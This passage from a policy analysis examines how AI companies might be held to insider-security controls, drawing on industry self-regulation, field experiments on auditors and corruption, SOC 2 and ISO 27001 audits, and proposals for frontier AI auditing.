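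The Tennessee Valley Authority allows a similar comparison within one company, because its coal ash had much weaker oversight than its nuclear reactors. A federal inspector oversaw the reactors, and so did the company's peers, through its membership of INPO. Electric utilities opposed regulation of coal ash, a toxic waste, and offered a voluntary plan instead, and the US Environmental Protection Agency stepped back from regulating it. In 2008 one of the Authority's dams in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

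### A power to bar people from an industry

Federal law gives the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers, a power over individuals that INPO does not have. Most firms that trade securities for the public must by law join FINRA, which can fine brokers, suspend them or bar them from working for any member firm. It can also bar those who refuse to hand over documents or answer questions. Anyone it punishes can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, and then to a court.

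FINRA's power to bar brokers from the industry is more useful to it than its power to fine them, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that it could not sue to collect its fines. A broker who wants to keep working has to pay, but the final-period problem arises again with one who is leaving the industry for good and can refuse.

A similar power to bar AI staff from the industry would make dismissal a much stronger threat, because no rival could hire the person afterwards. It would do less to deter someone who planned to sell a model's weights and retire. FINRA's record also suggests that an industry body may use such a power sparingly, since many of the financial advisers with misconduct records in Egan and colleagues' study were still working in the industry.

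Finance has also tried voluntary oversight. In 2004 the SEC began a programme that let the largest investment banks assess their own risks. The SEC ended it four years later, after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly misjudged their mortgage investments, and its chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed".

### Lessons from security rules in other industries

Most of these bodies were set up to prevent accidents or protect customers, whereas controlling insiders is a security problem. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compares seven American regimes that make private organisations protect sensitive data or dangerous facilities, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health records and payment cards.

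The electricity grid moved from voluntary reliability standards to legally enforceable ones. After a 1965 blackout cut power to more than 30 million people, the industry created a body to set voluntary standards, but some companies did not fully follow them. After decades of trying to persuade its members, the body concluded that it needed the state and asked Congress for legal powers. It got them after an even larger blackout in 2003, including the power to penalise companies.

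The payment card industry is the best counterexample. It wrote its own data security standard and set up a private council to run it, with banks, merchants and payment processors advising. A shop that wants to accept cards has a strong reason to comply. Even so, researchers found that some of the scanning tools used to verify compliance missed known weaknesses, and companies with serious flaws received certificates.

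Across the regimes, Mitch and colleagues found that organisations seldom comply fully when they only have to vouch for themselves. The Defense Department used to let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity. When it audited a sample in 2019, it found basic gaps, such as missing multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win a contract. Health regulators found similar gaps when they began auditing hospitals and insurers that had previously assessed themselves.

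The state's own enforcement also has gaps. The number of investigators for American health privacy rules fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and breaches rose sharply. Officials went more than a decade without updating their cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants. State enforcement can end more abruptly than an industry body's standards. The government can no longer enforce the chemical plant rules because the law behind them expired in 2023.

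Mitch and colleagues describe four options for AI companies and rate them as follows.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Security as a condition of federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

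These ratings are informed judgments. The researchers could not find enough public data on security performance to say which existing regime works best, and they interviewed few current employees of AI companies. They do see one advantage in AI, since a regime would have only a few companies to cover.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum falls far short of the industry-run option in the RAND study. Under that option, a company would register its models, undergo an outside audit and appear in a public register if it passed. The industry body could suspend or withdraw the company's certificate and publish the failure.

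Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum works on shared safety practices, supports research and helps members exchange information. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This could help against insiders, for instance if one company warned the others how a foreign intelligence service had tried to recruit its staff. But the Forum does not inspect its members' insider controls or grade their chief executives in front of one another. At most it could expel a company, which would still sell the same models to the same customers, and even strict rules would not bind competitors outside the Forum.

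AI companies would also find INPO harder to copy than oil companies would. American law requires a licence to run a reactor or drill offshore, and regulators could make membership of a safety body a condition of that licence. No such licence exists for training an AI model. AI companies also compete much more directly than the old utilities did, since most utilities had their own territories. INPO now faces this problem too. Place told Gallier that companies developing new reactors want to protect their designs, and that INPO is drafting nondisclosure agreements so that some of them will talk to it. Inspectors on loan from a rival AI company would see far more valuable secrets. Antitrust law may also restrict what AI companies can enforce together.

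### Promises that companies can rewrite

Without a stronger industry body, each AI company mostly binds itself through voluntary commitments. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six arrangements for governing AI, covering systems from sentencing software to frontier models, and calls voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design of the six. He includes them because in practice they govern the most capable systems.

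The companies' own documents allow them to retreat from their safety commitments. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 says that whether the company adopts its protocols may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

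Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause, citing competition. Its decision to narrow its insider standard in May 2025 is harder to attribute to competition, because the reason it gave was the investment required. Competition may explain why the money went elsewhere, but the documents do not show whether it does.

Companies can overcome race pressure with promises that are conditional on what their rivals do, but only if someone checks that every company is complying, because they will not take each other's word for it. The Forum has not taken on this job, though an industry body with inspectors could do it without any power to punish, much as the judge in Milgrom and colleagues' model kept traders honest by telling them whom to trust.

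### Private certifiers licensed by the state

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a hybrid system in which the government would authorise several private bodies and AI companies could choose to submit to one. The body would check that the company met a heightened standard of care. In return, the company would be protected from lawsuits over harm its customers caused by misusing its models.

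Ball thinks that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that competing bodies could try different methods. He also favors overseeing whole companies, including their internal processes and the models they use only internally, because a rule written for one kind of model soon goes out of date. This would suit insider controls, which protect models long before any customer sees them. A certifier could refuse to approve a company whose chief executive can switch off the access logs. The company would then face lawsuits that its certified rivals did not, so it would be penalized for lacking the control even before an insider had done harm.

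Competing certifiers may also attract clients by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of risky loans paid credit rating agencies to rate the loans, and the agencies gave many of them good ratings. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, with the government overseeing the bodies it authorises.

California considered a similar scheme in 2025, but a legislative committee put the bill on hold. The policy researcher Anton Leicht criticised the idea in *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, published in The Dispatch. He argues that companies would join only if lawsuits remained unpredictable enough to frighten them, so improving liability law would undermine the scheme. He also argues that private bodies cannot stop a company while it is acting recklessly, and that a developer who expects AI to transform the world may not care about a lawsuit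 years later. His main worry is that officials who rely on private certifiers will lose touch with the technology and become less able to act when only the state can. He would accept private governance if the government built up its own expertise at the same time.

Regulators that rely on industry bodies have not always kept the capacity to regulate on their own. The Interior Department came to depend on standards written by the oil industry's lobbyists and had little of its own to replace them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses data collected by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but it has kept its own inspectors and its power to close a plant. It also reviews INPO's accreditation of training programmes every year, and at least three of the five people who decide each accreditation come from outside the utilities. A government that licensed AI certifiers would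 need enough staff of its own to read a company's access logs and tell when a certifier had misread them.

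## Field experiments on auditors, peer monitoring and government inspection

A private certifier is useful only if it reports what it finds. Field experiments can show how often certifiers do this, which the histories of industry bodies cannot. Researchers change the enforcement for some factories or villages, chosen at random, and leave the rest alone, so any later difference between the two groups is probably due to the change. The experiments described here varied who did the checking, who paid for it and who could punish, but none removed the state altogether.

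### Factory auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must have a private auditor measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Normally the factory chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 factories (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

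Audit reports under the old system were mostly inaccurate. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile factory, so many auditors presumably made up some of their readings. Engineers from independent colleges repeated the measurements for the researchers. Auditors had reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for airborne particles, and had put 73% of them just under it. The engineers found that 59% were over the limit.

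For about half the factories, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers rechecked a random 20% of these auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, the researchers also paid the most accurate half of the auditors 50% more than the least accurate quarter.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

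Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). That figure depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity for slightly exceeding the limit, but did so more than 70% of the time when pollution was over ten times the limit. Honest auditors seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the state was likely to act on their reports, although the estimates for factories at different pollution levels are imprecise.

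Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. They argue that each change depends on the others. Without rechecks, auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If rechecks were introduced without random assignment, an auditor would still want a reputation for leniency to get rehired. They also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high, as the deterrence formula for a single insider predicts.

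### Who pays the auditors of supply chains

Clothing and electronics brands commonly use private auditors to inspect their suppliers' factories. In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked emergency exits that the standard prohibited.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The study is observational, since neither the payer nor the inspectors were randomly assigned. It compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories cannot explain the results.

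Auditors reported 8% fewer violations (about 5.9 instead of 6.5) when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did. They reported 4% fewer when someone on the team had inspected the factory before. Teams with more training reported more violations, and all-male teams reported fewer than mixed or all-female ones. No engineers rechecked the factories, so the study cannot show how many violations each team missed.

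The 8% difference is small compared with the 80% fall in Gujarat, though the two figures measure different things. The brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so an auditor may have wanted to satisfy the brand regardless of who paid. Changing who pays the auditor probably has less effect when the rest of the relationship stays the same.

### Government auditors and villagers in Indonesia

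The closest thing to a direct comparison of state and private monitoring is an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build a road with public money. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, told villages in randomly chosen districts that government auditors would definitely inspect their project. In the other districts, the chance of an audit was about 4%. After the roads were finished, Olken's engineers dug up samples to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel the builders had used. They also checked local prices and wages, then compared the likely cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent.

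Without the threat of a guaranteed audit, about 28% of the money was missing. The threat reduced this by about eight percentage points. It worked equally well in villages that auditors had not yet visited, so officials were responding to the expected audit, not to corrections auditors had ordered.

Olken also tried to strengthen monitoring by villagers. Project officials had to explain their spending at public meetings, but Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head could fill the room with supporters. In some villages Olken's team distributed 300 or 500 invitations, which raised attendance by about 40%. In others it added anonymous comment forms. The missing share fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

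The invitations reduced the theft of wages by 14 to 22 points, but they had no effect on the theft of materials, which made up most of the cost. Villagers seem to have known more about the missing materials than about the missing wages, so ignorance probably doesn't explain the difference. A worker who exposed stolen wages might get paid, whereas a thicker layer of gravel benefited everyone. Staff at an AI company may likewise be quicker to report a colleague who harms them than an executive whose access endangers the public.

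The comment forms reduced theft only where schools handed them out. Officials who helped distribute the forms could steer them to their supporters. An AI company's reporting channel would have the same flaw if it ran through the managers whom staff might want to report.

Even when villages were certain to be audited, almost a fifth of the money went missing. Auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were usually missing receipts or skipped procedures, which do not prove theft. Village officials were rarely prosecuted. They had more to fear from their neighbours, who did much of the punishing after the state's auditors read out their findings at an open meeting. Olken estimates that an audit cut the missing share to about 6% where the village head faced re-election within two years.

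Some officials may have switched to a form of corruption the auditors did not examine. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in other villages.

### Courts and voters in Brazil

Since 2003, Brazil has used public lotteries to choose towns for audits of how they spend federal money. The mayor can't choose the auditors or the projects they examine. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared towns that had been audited before with towns being audited for the first time. Auditors inspected both groups, so the researchers could measure corruption the same way in both.

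A past audit reduced corruption by about 8% and made later legal action, such as a police raid or a conviction, about 20% more likely. In towns with local media, the audit of one more neighbouring town also reduced corruption by 7.5%.

Audits can restrain mayors through the courts or through the voters. To separate the two effects, Avis and colleagues built a model of how mayors and voters respond to audits and fitted it to the data. They estimate that mayors' fear of legal consequences accounts for 72% of the fall in corruption, and elections for most of the rest. Second-term mayors, who could not run again, responded to audits about as much as first-term mayors, which also suggests that legal consequences mattered more than elections.

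The 72% covers more than state coercion, because the model's "legal" costs include everything an exposed mayor suffers apart from losing votes, such as damage to their reputation. The estimates are also imprecise, and the split depends on the model's assumptions. Even so, courts convicted more than 400 mayors of misconduct in 2009, up from fewer than 50 in 2004, and a conviction barred a mayor from public office for at least five years.

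In the model, a 10% increase in legal costs reduces corruption by about 9.8%. A 10% increase in the chance of an audit reduces it by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among second-term ones. Avis and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the audit agency warned 120 towns that it would inspect 30 of them a year later. The warning raised the risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points and reduced the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption by about 20%.

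Mayors resemble AI executives more than factory auditors do, because mayors run the organisation being inspected. The Brazilian results suggest that outside inspectors can restrain leaders who have no say over who inspects them or what the inspectors examine. But corruption fell by only 8%, so most of it remained.

### Foreign buyers in Bangladesh

The best experimental case for private enforcement comes from Bangladesh, where the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza building killed about 1,100 garment workers. Reporters and activists mostly blamed the foreign brands that bought clothes made there. According to the International Growth Centre, a research organisation, the brands and the government then agreed to divide responsibility for factory safety for five years.

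Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, worked with 29 of these multinational buyers. Bangladeshi law required factories to set up safety committees of workers and managers, but the state enforced it poorly. In an experiment lasting nearly a year, the buyers enforced the requirement at 41 randomly selected factories out of 84. Compliance and measures of physical safety improved in those factories compared with the others. Wages, employment and productivity did not fall.

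The buyers could not fine or arrest anyone, but a factory that ignored them risked losing orders. It is encouraging that they acted for people who were not their customers, since share prices suggest that companies usually pay little for harming outsiders. However, the buyers acted only after more than a thousand people had died.

The buyers were enforcing a rule written by the state. The improvement came from factories that were already well managed. Badly managed ones did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. Large customers could similarly press a well-run AI company to tighten its insider controls, but a company whose leaders had let the controls decay might not improve either. Customers would also find it harder to threaten to leave, because there are far fewer frontier AI companies than garment factories.

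### Using these methods at AI companies

In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the client hired its own auditor. Technology companies likewise hire the auditors who attest to their security. Anthropic's trust can reject an outside reviewer, but the company proposes the candidates. An industry body could go further by collecting fees from its members and assigning the reviewers itself.

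Duflo and colleagues suggest keeping the same auditor for longer than a year when the client is complicated. This applies to AI companies, whose systems take much longer to learn than a factory's chimneys. But Short and colleagues found that returning auditors reported less. One compromise is to keep the audit firm and rotate the people it sends.

Random rechecks work best against repeated wrongs. If engineers recheck 20% of an auditor's reports, the chance that they recheck at least one of *n* false reports is

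1 − 0.8^*n*.

If each report has a 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of facing a recheck on at least one of them. An insider may need to steal a model's weights only once, which would give similar checks only one chance to catch the theft.

A reduction that is impressive for missing road money may also be too small when the harm is catastrophic. Suppose each of ten AI companies has a 2% chance a year of losing its weights to an insider. Together they would suffer one theft every five years on average. If audits cut the risk by 30%, roughly as much as they cut missing money in Indonesia, there would still be a theft about every seven years. Telling the two rates apart would take decades of records, so nobody could run an experiment like the one in Gujarat on thefts of weights.

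The experiments are a better guide to the routine work that keeps insider controls effective. An employee may approve a colleague's request for access without reading it, or an administrator may forget to remove access when a job ends. Such lapses are frequent, easy to count and individually minor, much like excess pollution. Inspectors could check for them in random samples and recheck a share of each other's findings.

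Inspectors could also stage breaches. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which a monitor's employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. At an AI company, a tester could request access to the weights with a weak justification, to see whether the second approver refuses and whether the auditor later mentions it. Repeating the test with the chief executive's account would show whether the controls apply to the chief executive too. The company must not know the date, because an executive could switch the access controls back on for the test, just as factories in Gujarat could run their filters for the day when auditors made appointments.

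A skilled insider would still look for whatever the inspectors ignore, as the Indonesian officials may have done when they hired their relatives. Avis and colleagues found no sign that Brazilian mayors moved their corruption elsewhere, perhaps because the mayors could not predict which programmes the auditors would examine. But an AI company's security staff maintain the logs, so they may know exactly which ones the auditors read.

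The final-period problem was also milder in these experiments, because village officials had to keep living among the people who heard the auditors' findings. An engineer who sold model weights to a foreign government could leave the country before the next audit.

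## What SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certificates and customer audits test

Few businesses have the staff to inspect every software supplier they use, so they usually ask for an *attestation*, an independent accountant's or certifier's written opinion that stated controls exist or have operated. The two most familiar kinds are the SOC 2 report, which an accountant writes using criteria set by the American accounting profession, and the ISO 27001 certificate, which a certification body issues under an international standard. Both are decent evidence that a company does routine security work, such as closing the accounts of people who leave, but much weaker evidence that it could stop an engineer from misusing access the company intended them to have, or a chief executive from changing the controls.

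### How a SOC 2 audit works

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The company's managers describe the system they want examined and its controls, and sign a statement that the description is accurate and the controls work. An independent accountant then tests these claims and writes an opinion.

The accountant judges the controls against the *trust services criteria* of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). These cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and managers choose which categories to include. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) gives examples of good practice, called "points of focus", for each criterion. Auditors don't have to assess every point of focus, and managers can adapt them.

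In a SOC 2 audit, a company's own promises largely determine what its controls must achieve. Many criteria contain the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives", and those objectives are the company's commitments to customers and the system requirements that follow from them. An AI company that promises to keep customers' data private needs controls to do so. If it has never promised to prevent its chief executive from copying a model without anyone else's involvement, the auditor may have no reason to look for a control that does this.

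In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were well designed, normally as of a single date. A Type 2 report covers a period, often a year, and adds an opinion on whether the controls worked throughout. If an AI company requires a second person to approve access to model weights, a Type 1 auditor might confirm that the system prompts for the second approval. A Type 2 auditor would also check that each request in a sample from the year had it.

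*Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), a report from the British hosting company ANS, shows what a customer receives. It covers August 2024 to July 2025, and the criteria, controls and tests fill about 120 pages. The auditor concluded that the controls had operated effectively "in all material respects".

That wording allows for some failures. Auditors call a failed test an *exception*, and they qualify their opinion only if the exceptions are serious enough. The ANS report includes managers' responses to exceptions, which the auditor did not check. A customer who reads only the opinion would learn nothing about the exceptions.

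ANS also uses Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and the auditor did not examine Microsoft's controls. AI companies rent much of their computing power too, so a report on one could leave out the data centre where its model weights are stored. A customer would then need the cloud provider's own report to learn about the controls there.

### How ISO 27001 certification works

ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security, gives the company even more choice. The company sets the scope, which could be the whole business or a single product. It then assesses the risks to information within that scope and decides how to treat each one. The managers responsible for a risk must approve the treatment and accept whatever risk remains.

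A company seeking ISO 27001 certification compares its security plan with the 93 controls in an annex to the standard's 2022 edition. It records which controls it needs in a *statement of applicability* and justifies leaving out the rest. The annex includes controls on privileged access, on separating duties that one person should not combine, and on screening people before they join. The certification body reviews the company's documents, then visits to check whether the company follows them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit in each of the years between full audits.

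A company can hold a valid ISO 27001 certificate while accepting a serious risk from insiders, as long as it has assessed the risk properly and the right managers have signed off on it. Anthropic's decision in 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers would not necessarily have conflicted with ISO 27001. A customer learns less from the certificate than from a SOC 2 report, because the certificate states the scope but does not list the auditor's tests.

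### One engineer's year under audit

An engineer might join an AI company in January, get access to model weights in March, change teams in June and leave in October. If the weights are in the audit's scope, an auditor could check much of this.

The auditor can ask for the January records of the engineer's background check. The records would show that someone did the check, but not that it could have exposed a foreign agent.

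The March access falls under SOC 2 criterion CC6.3, which is reproduced in Powerpipe's *CC6.3 The entity authorizes, modifies, or removes access to data*. People should have only the access their work requires, and no one should hold incompatible duties. The owner of the information should authorise the access, and the company should remove it once the person no longer needs it, which for this engineer would be June. Cloudaware's *CC6.3-4 Reviews Access Roles and Rules* gives another point of focus, a periodic review to find people and accounts with access they shouldn't have. The auditor would check some of these reviews to see whether the company acted on them.

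While the engineer is working, the auditor can check that somebody else approved the engineer's changes to the company's systems. Under the points of focus revised in 2022, nobody should approve or test their own work, and remote staff should lose access as soon as their employment ends, according to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*. For October, the auditor would compare the personnel department's list of leavers with the dates their accounts closed.

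Sampling, like the random rechecks of auditors' reports, is better at detecting frequent failures than rare ones. An auditor who checks 25 cases has a 72% chance of finding at least one failure if the control fails 5% of the time, but only a 22% chance if it fails 1% of the time.

Now suppose that in April the engineer properly requests access to the weights, gives a good reason, gets a colleague's approval and then copies part of a file to sell. The request would pass even if the auditor sampled it, because every record is in order, so a larger sample wouldn't reveal the theft.

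The SOC 2 criteria address this kind of betrayal, since AICPA's definition of security includes controls that prevent or detect theft and improper use of information. The auditor might therefore confirm that the monitoring software was running and that security staff had followed up a sample of its alerts. But if the software raised no alert about the engineer, the staff would have had nothing to follow up. The auditor isn't looking for thieves, but the audit makes it more likely that the company has working detectors, which raises the engineer's chance of getting caught.

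The same tests can apply to AI agents. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) notes that the revised guidance covers the accounts of systems and services as well as those of employees and contractors. An auditor could check who owns each agent's account and what that account can access. This check would not reveal whether someone had given a harmful instruction to an agent with legitimate access.

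### Management override

A chief executive doesn't need to deceive the second approver if the head of security can switch off the second approval. This is management override, and the design of these audits makes it hard to catch. Managers write the description that the auditor tests, identify the risks and supply most of the records. If they leave an emergency account off the account list, the auditor's sample cannot include it. A careful auditor will test whether the list is complete, but does so on systems that the managers control.

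ANS's auditor acknowledges that any system of control has inherent limitations, including "the possibility of human error and the circumvention of controls". Auditors include standard wording like this to limit what readers conclude from their reports. These limitations also largely explain why a clean report is little evidence about leaders.

The SOC 2 criteria do touch on leadership. AICPA aligned them with the 17 principles of a widely used internal control framework, including one that the board should be independent of management and oversee internal controls. An auditor can read board minutes to check that directors discussed security, but the minutes won't show what the chief executive chose not to tell them.

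Auditors of company accounts face the same problem and have partly addressed it. They treat the possibility that managers will override controls as a risk at every company, however honest those managers seem, and must test unusual accounting entries for signs of it. Auditors of an AI company could similarly examine every occasion in the year when someone disabled a control or exempted an account from it, starting with the exemptions that senior people requested. This would work only if those people could not edit the log of exemptions.

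### What AI companies have certified

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) report in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclose ISO and SOC 2 certifications through online trust centres. They found little evidence that outside assurance at frontier developers covered governance of the whole company or compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks. It also largely left out the risks of using new models internally before release.

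A certification badge doesn't show whether research clusters and model weights were in scope. An auditor can apply the SOC 2 criteria to an entire company or to one division, and customers mostly want assurance about the product they buy. The machines that serve customers must hold the weights of the model being sold, so a product audit may well cover that copy. A research cluster may hold another copy of those weights and an unreleased model, and a report limited to the product would cover neither. Anyone relying on a report for reassurance about theft needs to check which systems it covers before reading the auditor's opinion.

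AICPA is updating its SOC 2 criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists proposed points of focus, including data poisoning, model monitoring and training data management. These could prompt auditors to look at some of the ways an insider might subvert a model. The new criteria would apply to audits starting on or after 31 December 2027, but the points of focus would remain optional unless AICPA changes how they work. AICPA is separately revising its rules for the description that managers write (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026).

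The AICPA has also joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, in developing a certification for AI systems and agents. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, describes the certification as a review of business risk. The Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. The risk that an AI agent will damage a business's operations is different from the risk that the agent's maker will lose its weights.

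It is hard to measure whether certification reduces breaches because, as with Responsible Care, companies choose whether to take part. Careful companies may be more likely to get certified, but so may companies whose valuable data attracts thieves. Companies in the payment card industry obtained certificates despite serious flaws, so the benefit can't be assumed.

### The allegations against Delve

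Auditors can also fail to do the tests. Delve, a start-up once valued at $300 million, sold software that used AI to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar documents. In March 2026 a former client, writing under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026), alleged in *Delve* that the company faked these documents by fabricating evidence, writing the auditors' conclusions itself and using firms that approved reports without checking them.

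Delve's founders denied this, calling the posts a smear campaign built on fabricated claims and data taken out of context, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve attributed the similarity between its clients' reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. The accusations come from one anonymous critic with inside material, and these articles do not prove them.

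The accounting profession was already worried about the same weakness before the Delve posts. In February 2026, Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* warned that promises of "fast and easy" audits threatened the credibility of SOC reports. It does not name Delve, but it describes the risk that firms rely too heavily on outside software and produce identical reports, risk assessments and sample sizes for different clients. AICPA told the accountants who review other firms' work that examining one SOC 2 audit is often not enough. If they see warning signs, they may now compare about five from different partners. A firm whose work fails can face follow-up reviews by an outside party.

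Private sanctions against Delve came quickly, without needing a court. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it, removed it from its directory, and Inc. reports that several clients announced they were moving to competitors. But these clients had a strong reason to leave because they feared their own certificates were worthless, and they acted only after someone published the accusations. An AI company's customers would have less reason to leave over a chief executive's emergency account.

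### What customers may inspect for themselves

A customer can ask for more than a report by negotiating the right to audit its supplier. European data protection law requires contracts that let a business audit any company that processes personal data for it. European banks and insurers must also secure rights of access and inspection from technology suppliers that support their critical functions. Many suppliers therefore agree to these private contract terms because the state requires them.

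Most customers have little bargaining power. A small firm that pays a few hundred dollars a month for an AI model accepts the standard terms, and will probably have to accept a SOC 2 report instead of a visit. A large bank, a government department or a cloud company that resells the model can demand more, but has few other frontier developers to turn to if the developer refuses.

Customers will normally use their bargaining power to protect their own data. A bank wants to know who at the AI company can read its staff's prompts, how long the company keeps them and whether it trains on them, because the bank is liable to its own regulator and customers if its data is mishandled. It gains much less from asking whether three people could together copy an unreleased model. Insurers also send AI companies questionnaires about their controls, but they too are concerned with their own losses.

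People outside these relationships can't easily ask. The ANS report is only for current and prospective customers, business partners, their auditors and advisers, and regulators who know enough to interpret it. People whom a stolen AI model might harm have no right to see an AI company's equivalent report.

Large buyers could still do more for the public at little cost to themselves. A government contract could require the supplier to include research clusters in its audit, report every override by a senior executive to the board and tell the customer if it weakens an insider control. The customer could keep the right to end the contract if the supplier refused to comply. Lazzarotti warns businesses in *The Delve Scandal* against treating a SOC 2 report as a box to tick. Reading the report would at least show them which of these terms to ask for.

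### A proposal for frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most ambitious plan to fix these gaps. Outside experts would examine the whole company, including its information security, its internal use of models and how its leaders make safety decisions. They would check the company's conduct against its own policies, regulations and industry best practice. A company could not pass simply by lowering its own standard, as it may be able to under SOC 2 and ISO 27001.

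The auditors would interview staff and have access to non-public records. They could see how the company allocates its computing power, which might expose a leader's secret project to train a model with hidden loyalties. Such training would need a lot of computing power, and auditors could compare the total in use with the amount needed for the projects the board knows about.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At the second level, which they suggest as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more of the company and rely less on what it tells them. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

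The second level could improve controls on staff, because an honest company has no reason to hide its engineers' access from an auditor. But a chief executive who abuses the controls has a reason to hide it, and nobody can yet perform an audit strong enough to be reliable against leaders. The second level would still make deception harder, because more people would have to lie, in interviews as well as on paper, and one of them might refuse.

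Brundage and colleagues also want to stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors. They propose standard terms, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between auditor and client. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. This makes sense, because auditors in Gujarat became much more honest under a new system that included central payment. A non-profit body with government-approved standards could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation.

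That body would punish auditors but not AI companies. If an auditor reported that a chief executive acting alone could read the weights, somebody else would have to act. The plan relies on buyers, investors and insurers to demand audits, and calls for governments to require them in public contracts.

Deep access also makes auditors insiders, who might steal a model's internals or take a bribe from someone who wants them. Brundage and colleagues propose sharing the most sensitive material with only part of the audit team, at the company's offices and under strict confidentiality agreements. Some of the 48 authors work for organisations that already assess AI companies' models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and may benefit if audits become common. But they admit that the two strongest levels don't work yet, which counts in their favour.

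### Auditors inside the company

Gomez and colleagues propose that AI companies set up an internal audit department, as banks and most listed companies have done. Its head would report directly to the board, which would approve the audit plan. The department could employ its own staff, hire an outside firm or combine a permanent head with outside specialists.

Internal auditors could examine how the company protects weights and who can override its controls. Gomez and colleagues judge that ordinary IT and security auditing skills transfer well to checking access controls and logs, while testing a model's dangerous abilities takes scarce AI specialists. Access and governance controls also change more slowly than models, so findings about them stay valid for longer than findings about the models themselves. An internal team could check these controls far more often than an annual SOC 2 audit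 does, and could look beyond the product that the audit covers.

The team would need protection from the people it audits. A chief executive who can cut its budget or dismiss its head can discourage awkward questions without forbidding them. Gomez and colleagues cite concerns that true independence is difficult in fast-moving companies run by their founders. They suggest limiting how long auditors can use sensitive information and how much of it they can see at once, which would reduce the risk that an auditor steals it. But a chief executive could use such limits as an excuse to keep important records from auditors.

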